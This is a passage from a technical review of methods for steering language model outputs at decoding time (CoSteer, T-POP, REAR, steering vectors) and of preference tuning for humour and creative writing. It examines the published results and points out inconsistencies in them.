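This method resembles DExperts, except that one model under two prompts replaces the expert and the anti-expert. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary prompting. Suppose the instruction to write like a six-year-old gives "big" a probability of 0.2 and "substantial" 0.1, while the default prompt gives them 0.05 and 0.2. "Big" is then twice as likely as "substantial" at α = 0 and 16 times as likely at α = 1.

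The method reduced the reading-level error for all five models, which came from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo families. The average error fell from 2.74 grades with the prompt alone to 2.17 with α = 1 and 2.06 with α = 2. Qwen 2.5 14B improved most, from 3.36 grades to 1.78. As with SWAI, these figures measure surface features of the text, and no readers judged whether it sounded like a six-year-old.

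Stronger steering worsened some results on other tests. On a test of instructions that a program can check, such as length limits, all five models did better with α = 1 than with the prompt alone, and Llama's strict accuracy rose from 71.8% to 80.3%. With α = 2, four models did worse than with the prompt alone. In another test, the prompt restricted the model to one subject, such as medicine. Llama refused many more irrelevant questions as α increased, but the share of relevant questions it accepted fell from 98.9% to 72.5% and then to 43.9%. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance stayed stable or rose, but it fell for every model in their table.

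Neither ConGenBench nor the SWAI experiments include a generator that was preference-tuned for the quality being tested, such as a model trained with DPO on readers' choices between more and less exciting stories. A chat model tuned for general helpfulness is a poor substitute, because that training can work against the requested style. Dong and colleagues argue that it makes it harder for models to stop behaving like capable assistants. When they told Qwen 2.5 14B to play a student who struggles with mathematics, it still solved 91% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 11% under logit steering at α = 2.

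## Steering towards one person's preferences

Dong and colleagues' formula for amplifying a system prompt also works with a description of one reader's tastes. The description can be a sentence such as "I like short, dry answers" or a profile with samples of the person's writing. The model again runs twice per token, here with and without the description, and the steered logits are

z(without) + λ × (z(with) − z(without)).

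Here λ = 1 gives ordinary prompting, and a higher λ exaggerates whatever the description changed.

Pei, Yang and Klein (2023) steered with this kind of difference in *PREADD*, using a sentence placed before the prompt as the description. A negative λ steers away from the description, so a sentence introducing offensive text can make the output less offensive. They tested the method on toxicity, gender bias and sentiment and reported that it did better than prompting on all three.

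Later methods steer towards personal preferences. *CoSteer* (2026) points out that Linear Alignment (2024) amounts to the formula above. Amulet (2025) adjusts the probabilities repeatedly before choosing each token, with a penalty for changing them too much.

By Bayes' rule, if the model's probabilities are consistent, the probability of a text with the description, divided by its probability without it, is proportional to the probability of the description given the text. Steering amplifies this ratio, so it favours text from which one could guess the description. This can differ from the text the person would enjoy, since someone who likes dry humour may not want every sentence to be noticeably dry.

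### CoSteer: a small model with a private profile

To use the formula with a large model in the cloud, the user has to send the description to that model. CoSteer keeps the description on the user's device, where a small model runs both with and without it. The large model receives only the request and the text so far. For each token, the device receives the large model's logits, adds a multiple of the difference between the small model's logits with and without the description, picks a token and sends it back. CoSteer uses the same arithmetic as proxy-tuning, but with a prompted small model instead of a tuned one.

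*CoSteer* presents the calculation as online learning. The device updates the probabilities 20 times per token, each time weighing the small model's difference, the distance already moved and a KL penalty. But every update adds a multiple of the same difference, so the total is also a multiple of it, and changing the number of updates is another way to set the steering strength. With the default settings, the published formula adds about 1.8 times the difference after 20 updates and 0.48 times after one. If the description doubles a word's odds against another word in the small model, steering multiplies those odds in the large model by 3.4 after 20 updates and 1.4 after one.

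CoSteer tests its method with five pairs of models on four traits: creative, verbose, concise and uplifting. It uses 200 prompts from each of four datasets and scores the replies with ArmoRM, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. The table averages the scores over the four traits.

| Large and small model | Small model with description | Large model without | CoSteer | Large model with description |
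| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5B | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 32B and 7B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 8B and 0.6B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 |

Steering clearly improved the scores with the first three pairs, but in the second pair the 7B model did as well on its own, so the user did not need the cloud model. Steering with the 0.6B model hardly changed the larger models' scores. *CoSteer* suggests that its KL penalty limits steering when the two models differ greatly in size, but if the default settings applied throughout, the multiplier was the same for every pair. It seems more likely that the 0.6B model's difference contained little useful information, since telling that model to be concise raised its own concision score only from 0.598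 to 0.600.

Giving the large model the description directly worked better than CoSteer in 15 of the 20 combinations of model pair and trait. *CoSteer* treats this approach as a near-upper bound because it would reveal the description to the cloud. It is the obvious alternative for a user who doesn't mind sharing the description.

The human evaluation used longer texts (abstracts, product reviews and online posts), each meant to match a particular person's earlier writing. Five PhD candidates rated texts for ten items of each kind on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the three kinds, the large model's personalisation score averaged 3.58 without the person's past writing, 3.95 with CoSteer and 4.10 with the past writing in its prompt. Overall quality averaged 4.13, 4.10 and 4.30 in the same three settings. CoSteer improved personalisation most in posts, from 3.55 to 4.15. In reviews, personalisation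 rose from 3.40 to 3.80, but overall quality fell from 4.15 to 3.90.

These differences are uncertain because the sample was small and *CoSteer* doesn't report how much the ratings varied. Five people rating ten texts in whole numbers also couldn't produce averages such as 3.85, so the published figures may be rounded or come from fewer ratings. The raters were not the people whose style the texts were meant to match, so they could judge whether a review resembled someone's earlier reviews but not whether that person would have accepted it as their own.

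One comparison, in CoSteer, did include fine-tuned generators, which were small models trained with LoRA on 1,000 examples per writing task. For abstracts, the tuned 1.5B model scored 40.7 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the person's own text, and CoSteer with the 7B model scored 43.0. The tuned model was much smaller, and its training examples came from many people. The experiment did not include a large model tuned on the same examples, a model tuned for one person, or any preference tuning, and the human raters saw none of the fine-tuned text.

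### T-POP: learning from a user's choices

A description of a user's preferences helps only if the user can say what they like. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with no information about the user and learns from their choices between pairs of replies. It trains a small reward model for each user and steers with that, rather than comparing the model's logits with and without a description.

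In each round, T-POP generates two replies to the user's request. For the first, it works like ARGS with 40 candidates per step, but adds the reward to each token's probability instead of its logit. For the second, it also adds a bonus for tokens whose reward is uncertain, so that the user's choice between the replies provides new information for training the reward model. The user picks the better reply, and T-POP trains the reward model on all the choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry model. The bonus seems to matter, since in a test on concise replies, the score after 20 choices was 0.64 with it and 0.51 when the second reply was a random sample from the base model.

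With that change, tokens with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 start out almost equal, whereas their logits differ by 4.6. A small error in the reward can then promote a very unlikely token. This may be why the score fell from 0.656 to 0.633 when Qu and colleagues increased the number of candidate tokens from 40 to 80.

T-POP was tested on the same four traits as CoSteer, with GPT-4o playing the user for 100 rounds. The table shows average ArmoRM scores over four datasets. Beam search keeps the 16 most promising partial texts at each step instead of one.

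| Base model and trait | Unsteered | Preference prompt | Beam search | Linear Alignment | Amulet | T-POP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, creative | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B, verbose | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B, concise | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B, uplifting | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
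| Qwen2 7B, creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2 7B, verbose | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2 7B, concise | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2 7B, uplifting | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, creative | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verbose | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, concise | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
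| Llama 3.1 8B, uplifting | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

T-POP had the best score in ten of the twelve rows. The exceptions were creative and uplifting text with Llama, where Amulet scored higher. However, Amulet's published averages in those two rows don't quite match its scores on the four datasets, which average 0.56 for creative text and 0.52 for uplifting text. If the dataset scores are right, T-POP was slightly ahead on uplifting text. Qu and colleagues did not include a fine-tuned generator or human raters.

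Another T-POP experiment simulated user mistakes by reversing some of GPT-4o's choices at random. The goal was to make Llama write concisely. The score was 0.451 before any training and 0.656 with every choice recorded correctly. With about half of the choices reversed, they were no more informative than coin tosses, yet the score still reached 0.610. With nine in ten reversed, T-POP should have learned to be long-winded and scored below 0.451, but it scored 0.493.

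Qu and colleagues take the results at lower error rates as a sign of robustness, and reversing 37 of the choices lowered the score only to 0.649. But with coin-toss feedback, more than three-quarters of the improvement remained, even though the choices no longer reflected what the user wanted. The paper reports only one score for each error rate, so an unusual run could explain part of this. If it doesn't, much of T-POP's lead in this test came from something other than learning the user's preference.

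### What the trait scores measure

ArmoRM gave unsteered Llama 3.1 8B a creativity score of about 0.70 in CoSteer's experiments and 0.33 in T-POP's, on prompts from the same four datasets. The scores are therefore on different scales, and we can't use them to compare the methods. A more serious discrepancy is that describing the preference to Llama in a prompt raised its creativity score by 0.18 in CoSteer's experiments but by only 0.01 in T-POP's. If T-POP's preference prompt was poorly worded, or the scoring missed its effect, T-POP's advantage over that prompt shows little.

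GPT-4o's judgments suggest that the scoring did miss something. GPT-4o judged Mistral's prompted replies more creative than its unsteered ones in 92.6% of pairs, even though prompting had raised the average ArmoRM score by only 0.01. T-POP won 99.4% of its comparisons with unsteered replies, a much smaller lead over the prompt than the ArmoRM scores suggest. For concise text from Qwen2, the prompt had a slightly higher win rate than T-POP, at 91.0% to 89.9%. GPT-4o is not an independent judge either, since it had also simulated T-POP's user. Qu and colleagues repeated one set of comparisons with two other judges, and T-POP won 98.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 90.9% with Qwen3-235B. Averaged over all three judges, however, T-POP and Amulet had almost the same win rate, at 95.5% and 95.4%.

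ArmoRM's trait scores also seem to include general quality. In *CoSteer*, unsteered replies from Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than those from the 1.5B model both for being verbose (0.69 against 0.52) and for being concise (0.70 against 0.61), though neither model had received a description. Replies can't be both more verbose and more concise, so the higher scores may reflect better writing. A steering method that made replies generally better would then raise all four scores, whoever the user was.

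The four traits also differ in how easy they are to detect. A word count captures most of what makes a reply concise or verbose. Cheerful words are good evidence that a text is meant to be uplifting, but some readers find relentless cheerfulness tiring. Creativity is the hardest to detect, because unusual adjectives can make a stale idea look original. T-POP's average lead over the preference prompt across the three models was still similar for every trait, between 0.14 and 0.16. The experiments also limited replies to 128 tokens, which left little room to be verbose.

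Even a perfect trait score would not show that a particular person was satisfied. GPT-4o's instruction for the first trait, that the answer should be "creative as much as possible", applied to every request. Someone who enjoys creative stories may still want a plain answer about a train timetable. Testing whether personal steering works would require the people who supplied the preferences to judge the results.

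### One model for many users

The practical argument for steering is that one set of weights can serve everyone. Fine-tuning a generator for each of 10,000 users would require 10,000 training runs and enough data from every user. With T-POP, a service stores only a small reward model per person. In the concise-text test, T-POP scored 0.56 after five choices, compared with 0.44 for the preference prompt and 0.53 for Linear Alignment. Learning this quickly would be valuable for new users, who have no history to train on, if the scores reflected what they wanted. However, T-POP took about 23 seconds per reply, while Amulet took 11.

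With CoSteer, changing the preference only requires editing the description, and the large model doesn't have to process a long profile. *CoSteer* estimates that putting a 1,000-token profile in the large model's prompt takes about 3.3 times as much computation as its own method. However, CoSteer requires an exchange between the device and the cloud for every token.

This protects some privacy because the cloud never receives the profile, but it does receive the finished text, one token at a time. Steering favours text that makes the profile easier to guess, so an email written to suit someone's job and family circumstances may reveal both. CoSteer mentions that a filter on the device could remove personal details before sending the text.

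Prompting also lets one model serve many users. Steering is worth the extra resources only if it produces better text than prompting does or protects information that the prompt would reveal.

### Ranking whole replies

The difference between the two runs doesn't have to change the tokens at all. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, use it to choose among replies that the model has written in the ordinary way. Leaving aside an optional discount for later tokens, the score of a reply is

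(1 − λ) × log p(reply without the preference) + λ × log p(reply with the preference).

The derivation treats the model as if it maximised two rewards, one for answering the question and one for respecting the preference, and then increases the weight of the second.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. Suppose a suggestion to join a study group has a log-probability of −50 without the preference and −48 with it, while a suggestion to collect points in an app has −45 without it and −46 with it. At λ = 1, the app scores higher because it is the more probable reply. At λ = 20, the value used in their work, the study group scores −10 and the app −65.

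Multiplying the difference by 20 at every token would probably ruin the prose. In a ranking, it only affects which reply is chosen from candidates the model wrote normally. Ranking also applies λ to the complete text, so it avoids the approximation that comes from amplifying one token at a time. The drawback is that ranking can only choose among the replies the model wrote, so if they all suggest games, the user gets a game.

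The table compares REAR with Linear Alignment and Amulet on Qwen2.5 7B. The tree search builds replies in steps and continues the highest-scoring branches, using about as much computation as best-of-16. "Self-judged" means the model itself rated the 16 replies. The first three tests come from PrefEval, a benchmark of conversations in which the user states or implies a preference. Multifaceted Bench checks replies against detailed personal requirements, and Ping-Pong tests role-playing.

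| Test | Unsteered | Linear Alignment | Amulet | Best-of-16, self-judged | Best-of-16, REAR | Tree search, REAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated preference | 67.0 | 64.2 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| Implied preference, multiple choice | 71.5 | 78.0 | 70.4 | 74.7 | 78.2 | 78.6 |
| Implied preference, written reply | 12.0 | 12.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 16.2 | 19.1 |
| Multifaceted Bench | 75.3 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
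| Ping-Pong | 2.97 | 3.01 | 2.87 | 3.01 | 3.07 | 3.03 |

Ranking did better than both logit-steering methods in every row, and steering was sometimes worse than leaving the model alone. Amulet's large gains in T-POP's experiments did not recur here, which is another reason to doubt that a higher ArmoRM trait score means a better personal fit. But REAR used far more computation than generating a single steered reply. Separating the effect of the signal from that of the extra attempts would require ranking 16 replies from Amulet or Linear Alignment too. The fairest comparison in the table is between the two ways of choosing from 16 replies, where REAR led by 5.1 points on stated preferences and by 3.5 and 3.3 on implied ones. It led by only 0.2 on Multifaceted Bench and 0.06 on Ping-Pong, where all the scores are close to 3.

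REAR doesn't solve the problem of models forgetting preferences. Zhang and colleagues inserted unrelated conversation between the stated preference and the question. After five turns, the tree search's score fell from 77.7 to 33.4 and the unsteered model's from 67.0 to 13.3. After 100 turns, the scores were 7.2 and 4.0. The study did not test a fine-tuned generator.

### Several preferences at once

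A person's taste combines many traits. The best evidence on combining them comes from activation steering, which changes a model's hidden states instead of its logits. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, built a vector for each of 36 writing preferences. Each vector is the average difference in activations between replies that show the trait and replies that don't. They tested the vectors on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT models as judges.

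Bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis and formal or informal tone were among the ten most effective traits in both models. Rhyme, screenplays, conditional sentences and the style of a tweet were among the bottom ten. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that steering works best for familiar styles that affect a whole text. A vector pushes every token the same way, but rhyme matters mainly at the end of a line. The formula at the start of this section computes a new difference for each token, so it could in principle favour a rhyming word only where a rhyme is needed, although none of these studies tests that.

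Many vectors also lost strength on new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues tuned them on short questions, such as how to improve one's public speaking, then used them for summaries and emails. Second-person writing and headers transferred badly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. A steering strength chosen on one kind of request may therefore be wrong for another, even when the preference is the same.

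Combining two vectors lowered the average trait score by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the combination method. Gentler combinations kept the text coherent, but one trait often dominated. Each simulated user had four preferences, and when four vectors were combined, most methods produced text that on average no longer expressed the traits.

Logit steering with a description may avoid some of this, because one description can list several preferences and the model combines them, but there is little evidence so far. Qu and colleagues tested three pairs of traits, such as creative and concise. T-POP and Amulet scored almost the same on each pair, averaging 0.559 and 0.556. They did not report how well the outputs matched each trait separately.

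## Why qualities that readers judge are harder to steer

Logit steering has matched or beaten fine-tuned generators in several tests of sentiment, topic and toxicity. On excitement, it did only slightly better than no steering and worse than a prompt. The table compares the main cases and adds two newer studies. *HumorGen* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) trained a small model to write jokes. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (Tran, Bao and Carpuat, 2026) imitated individual writers with A3S, which adds vectors to a model's hidden states.

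| Steering method and signal | Fine-tuned comparator | Attribute | Judge | Result (steering first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE, classifier trained on prefixes | GPT-2 trained on model-written text | Topic | People | On-topic score 0.76 against 0.24 |
| PPLM, sentiment classifier acting on hidden states | GPT-2 tuned on human choices | Positive tone | People | 84.4% positive against 13.3% |
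| GeDi, class-conditional guide | Prior CTG (prefix-tuning) | Sentiment | Three classifiers | 91.2% against 92.6% |
| CriticControl, predicted reward | PPO, same reward model | Positive film reviews | Classifier | 90% against 94% |
| DExperts, expert and anti-expert | PPO, Perspective as reward | Toxicity | Perspective | 12.8% toxic against 4.4% |
| DExperts, expert and anti-expert | Quark, Perspective as reward | Toxicity | People | More toxic in 14% of pairs, less in 10% |
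| TRACE, token weights | DPO | Toxicity | Perspective | 2.6% toxic for both (GPT-2) |
| Proxy-tuning, small chat model | Llama 2 70B chat | Open-ended helpfulness | GPT-4 | 88.0% wins against 90.4% |
| PARGS, reward model for fragments | DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | GPT-4 | 27% wins against 59% |
| LLMdoctor, token rewards | DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | GPT-4o | 57.8% wins against 35.8% |
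| CoSteer, private profile | Small model tuned with LoRA | One writer's style | Word overlap | 43.0 against 40.7 (abstracts) |
| A3S, vectors in hidden states | TinyStyler, trained on writers' styles | One writer's style | People | Preferred in 61.6% of untied judgments |
| FUDGE, labels from GPT-3.5 | None | Excitement | People | 6.97, against 6.76 unsteered and 7.55 with a prompt |
| T-POP, simulated user's choices | None | Creativity and three other traits | Reward model | Above unsteered text in all 12 tests |
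| None | HumorGen, with and without DPO | Humour | LLM judges | No steered system tested |

None of these experiments had people compare logit steering with a generator preference-tuned for humour, empathy or creative writing. The closest are PPLM's 45 pairs on positive tone and 20 comparisons of PARGS with DPO on general instructions. The claim that steering trails preference tuning on such qualities therefore needs other evidence.

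The excitement ratings suggest that steering does little to improve qualities that readers judge. There are four plausible reasons: the steering signal may not match readers' taste, the quality may depend on words that come much later in the text, the base model may rarely generate a suitable idea, and strong steering may make the prose worse. Each could also limit a preference-tuned generator.

### How well judges predict readers' taste

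Experts often disagree about creative writing, but more about some aspects than others. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects kappa values from earlier studies, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts applied pass-or-fail tests to creative writing, kappa was 0.27 for coherence, about 0.40 for originality and 0.66 for theme. Annotators who verified factual claims reached 0.68 in one study, but three fact-checkers reached only 0.38 in another. Values from different studies are only roughly comparable, but experts can apparently agree about a story's theme almost as well as some annotators agree about facts.

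Reward models can learn some of the preferences that readers share. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts, and treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. They trained reward models on 43,827 pairs and tested them on 2,480 others. The best trained models picked the more popular story 78% of the time. The best LLM judge not trained on these pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%, and two small open models scored under 60%.

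Reward models can also learn surface cues such as length. In the original pairs, the more popular story was the longer one 65% of the time. Fein and colleagues balanced the lengths for their main dataset, but also trained a reward model without this step. That model strongly preferred longer stories, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%. Steering with it could reward a story just for being long.

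Accuracy on human-written stories also carried over poorly to model-written stories, which steering has to choose between. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd workers to compare the reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring story for each prompt. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. This may be because a model's stories resemble each other more than stories by different people do, or because upvotes pool many readers' opinions, while each of these choices came from one person.

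Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found even lower agreement after removing easy cues by filtering out texts with serious grammatical or factual errors and pairs with large differences in length. Their 1,800 pairs of model-written texts cover eight genres in English and Chinese. Reward models that output a single score chose the text that annotators preferred 52.7% of the time, and LLM judges did so 53.9% of the time. The best LLM judge reached 58.5% on humorous writing in English. At least two of three annotators had to agree on each pair, so a randomly chosen annotator would match the recorded choice at least 67% of the time, although that annotator's own vote helped determine the choice.

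One reward model, which writes out its reasoning before choosing, did much better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. Ying and colleagues present 81.8% as the result for reward models that reason, but the two others they tested scored between 50.3% and 62.6%, and the average for all three across both languages is about 65%. In the *LitBench* experiments, training a reward model to reason first lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably help, but the best result shows that a model can predict these annotators' choices fairly well.

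Humour is harder to predict. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a sentence. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, chose from the same cards in 4,947 rounds. The models matched the player's choice 13% to 18% of the time, where chance is 10%. Picking whichever of the ten cards players choose most often overall would have matched 19% of the time. Nobody else judged the same rounds, so it is unclear how well another person would have done.

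The models agreed with each other much more, in 21% to 45% of rounds, partly because four of the five chose jokes about the body far more often than people did. A steering classifier trained on an LLM's labels, like the one in the excitement test, may learn these shared preferences instead of readers' preferences.

A similar gap appears in Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give short answers to a prompt. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between people's ratings and those of language models. Answers that ignored the prompt were unfunny to people but often got high scores from the models.

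### HumorGen: training on a judge's taste

Preference tuning can suffer from the same poor labels. HumorGen began as Qwen 2.5 7B, an instruction-tuned model with seven billion parameters. To create its training data, Ajayi and Mitra had two larger teacher models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 headlines and word pairs. The prompts gave the teachers six comic personas, such as a cynic, an absurdist and an anxious overthinker. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the jokes in pairs, and its choices determined each joke's rating.

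The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 12,000 jokes, the ten highest-rated for each prompt. They then trained a second version with DPO on 6,000 pairs, each with one of the top five jokes and one of the bottom five. They trained a third version on all 24 jokes for each prompt, with more weight on those that Llama had rated highly.

To test the results, 15 models wrote jokes for 400 new prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B judged 42,000 pairs. In the ratings below, a model with a 400-point lead over another wins ten times as often as it loses.

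| Model | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 1336 |
| Kimi-K2 (one of the teachers) | 1260 |
| HumorGen, supervised fine-tuning only | 1128 |
| HumorGen with DPO | 1124 |
| HumorGen trained on all 24 jokes | 1071 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1059 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B before training | 643 |

These ratings imply that the supervised fine-tuned model wins about 94% of its comparisons with the original Qwen, while adding DPO made no measurable difference. None of the 15 systems used logit steering. The ranked jokes could have been used to train a FUDGE classifier to steer either the original Qwen or the fine-tuned model.

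Llama had chosen the training jokes, so a model trained on them had an advantage when Llama judged the test. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, ranked the models similarly, but the card-game results show that language models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. *HumorRank* (Ajayi and Mitra, 2026) warns that no LLM judge reliably evaluates humour by default, so it asks the judge to identify each joke's comic mechanism and delivery as well as choose a winner. It reports that, on pairs of good jokes, this judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is a low standard if people rarely agree.

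For HumorGen, three master's students each compared the same 60 pairs of jokes. All three agreed on 31.7% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from random choices. Llama, the judge, matched the students' majority choice in 58.3% of pairs. Ajayi and Mitra call this well above chance, but with 60 pairs the standard error is about 6.5 points, so chance could easily explain it. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 for the students and the judge together. If every vote was for one of the two jokes, the published agreement rates imply an alpha below 0.1.

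Only five of the 60 pairs compared the DPO version with the supervised one, too few to tell whether people noticed a difference. But the judges' ratings show that preference tuning can fail to improve humour, even when rated by the judge that supplied the preferences.

Another result suggests that Llama may favour jokes written the way models write. When the researchers trained HumorGen further on 998 jokes by a stand-up comedian, the model's rating fell from 1128 to 666. They attribute the fall to the difference between live comedy and written jokes. Llama may also have favoured jokes that resembled the ones it preferred from the teacher models. Only human ratings could distinguish between the two explanations.

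### How preference tuning averages readers' tastes

Readers also disagree because their tastes differ, and better labels would not remove that disagreement. Suppose 70% of readers prefer a dry joke, 30% prefer a silly one, and the reference model writes both equally often. The Bradley–Terry scores that fit these choices differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The ideal preference-tuned model multiplies the odds of the dry joke by exp(0.85/β). At β = 1, it writes the dry joke 70% of the time, which matches the share of readers who prefer it. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, it writes the dry joke 99.98% of the time, so the 30% who prefer silly jokes almost never get one.

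Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, observed this pattern when they trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia 2.8B with DPO. They tracked each pair's reward margin, which is the score implied by DPO for the preferred reply minus that for the rejected one. The margin rose for majority preferences, but for minority preferences it stayed below zero and kept falling. This is not a sign of poor optimisation, since even a perfectly trained model would have a margin of −0.85 in the joke example for readers who prefer the silly joke.

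Their remedy, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model choose a belief before it writes. The belief was an opinion on a global issue in one task and a film rating in another. Training teaches the model to choose each belief as often as the group holds it, then uses DPO to favour replies that fit the chosen belief. Yao and colleagues report that DPO moved the models further from the group's distribution of beliefs and GDPO moved them closer. Using GDPO for humour would require knowing each reader's sense of humour, which is harder to label than a star rating.

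Exact logit steering with the same reward and β would produce the same 99.98%, so steering does not inherently protect minorities. However, it can use a different reward model for each user.

Preference tuning can reduce variety in ways that readers notice. In the toxicity experiments, DPO made GPT-2's continuations less varied and TRACE did not, but PARGS and DPO were about equally varied on general instructions. Ajayi and Mitra also cite a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting, in which 90% of 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT repeated the same 25 templates. ChatGPT is preference-tuned, but determining how much of the repetition came from tuning would require the same test on its untuned base model.

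### When the payoff comes late

An ordinary opening can make a joke's punchline possible. A steering method must judge the opening before the punchline exists, which is difficult when the opening only slightly raises the chance of success. Suppose the base model produces an on-topic text 60% of the time after one opening and 30% after another. One needs about 20 continuations of each opening for the difference between the estimated rates to be twice its standard error. If the rates are 2% and 1%, as they might be for a really funny joke, one needs about 1,200. FUDGE should double the odds of the better opening in both cases, but it has much weaker evidence to learn from in the second. A classifier can pool evidence from similar openings, so these numbers indicate relative difficulty, not the size of the dataset needed.

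Readers seem to care about such long-range choices. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the Reddit pairs and found that the preferred stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. LLM judges were also right more often when their explanations discussed the plot.

Accurate soft values would solve this problem, but common approximations can favour the wrong opening, as the example with two openings showed. Preference tuning faces a similar problem during training, since DPO gets one label per pair and PPO usually gets one score per finished text. Both need many examples to learn which early words mattered. They learn this before anyone uses the model, but not necessarily more accurately.

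In two experiments that scored only finished texts, the signal was weak even without the difficulty of judging unfinished ones. In the comparison of 64 complete stories, the reward model's top choice had only a modest lead among readers. Reranking complete stories for excitement did not raise readers' ratings.

Ajayi and Mitra trained versions of HumorGen to write out a comic idea before the joke, which might help a model prepare a punchline. They removed this plan before judging. Llama rated all three planning versions below their counterparts without planning, while Qwen rated two of the three, including the DPO version, slightly above theirs. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the planning versions tended to explain the joke instead of telling it. Other ways of training a model to plan may work better.

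### Ideas the base model rarely proposes

Logit steering changes the probabilities of text that the base model could already write. Most methods narrow the choice by considering only the most likely tokens. If a joke depends on a word that the base model ranks fiftieth, ARGS with ten candidates cannot choose it at that point, even with a perfect reward model.

Good writing may use unusual words more often. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) reports that professional writers' text is less predictable than text from language models. But unpredictability is a poor guide to quality. Among the human continuations, its average rank correlation with quality scores from a reward model trained on experts' preferences was only 0.07. Raising the probability of unusual words would therefore be a poor way to improve quality.

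The KL penalty ties preference tuning to its reference model in the same way. If the reference model never writes an idea, the ideal preference-tuned model never writes it either. If the reference model writes the idea once in a million replies, a high enough reward can in theory make it common, but PPO has to sample it first. The idea has under a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 replies from the reference model. A guide that detects the idea from its first few words could make it appear sooner, if the steering method doesn't filter those words out.

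Supervised fine-tuning can give a model material from outside. HumorGen improved after fine-tuning on jokes written by larger models, but DPO then added no measurable gain. It is unclear from the ratings whether the jokes gave the model new ideas or mainly improved its delivery. Either way, a developer can fine-tune a model on good jokes and then steer it.

### Why stronger steering damages the prose

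Rarer attributes require a larger departure from the base model. If a fraction P of the base model's texts have an attribute, the smallest KL divergence at which every text has it is −ln P. This minimum is 0.69 for an attribute found in half of all texts and 4.6 for one found in a hundredth of them. It applies to every method, whether the method trains the weights or adjusts the logits.

This departure need not harm fluency. The distribution with the smallest divergence contains only the base-model texts that have the attribute, in their original proportions. If the base model's funny texts are as fluent as its other texts, a perfectly steered model will be fluent too. Fluency suffers from errors in the steering signal, which a high steering strength amplifies, and from steering more strongly than Bayes' rule requires. Preference tuning has the same problem when it optimizes too hard against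 a faulty reward, which may explain the unnatural prose of the tuned GPT-2 in the PPLM experiment.

A3S steers hidden states rather than logits, but it shows the trade-off between matching a style and preserving meaning. As Tran and colleagues raised the steering strength, a measure of stylistic similarity improved until the strength reached about 0.5. Beyond that, the rewritten text quickly lost the meaning of the original. The best strength varied between texts, so they searched for a suitable value for each one, rejecting repetitive or endless output and penalising large changes to the model's predictions. This achieved about the same stylistic similarity as the best fixed strength and preserved more of the meaning, but it required several extra attempts at each text.

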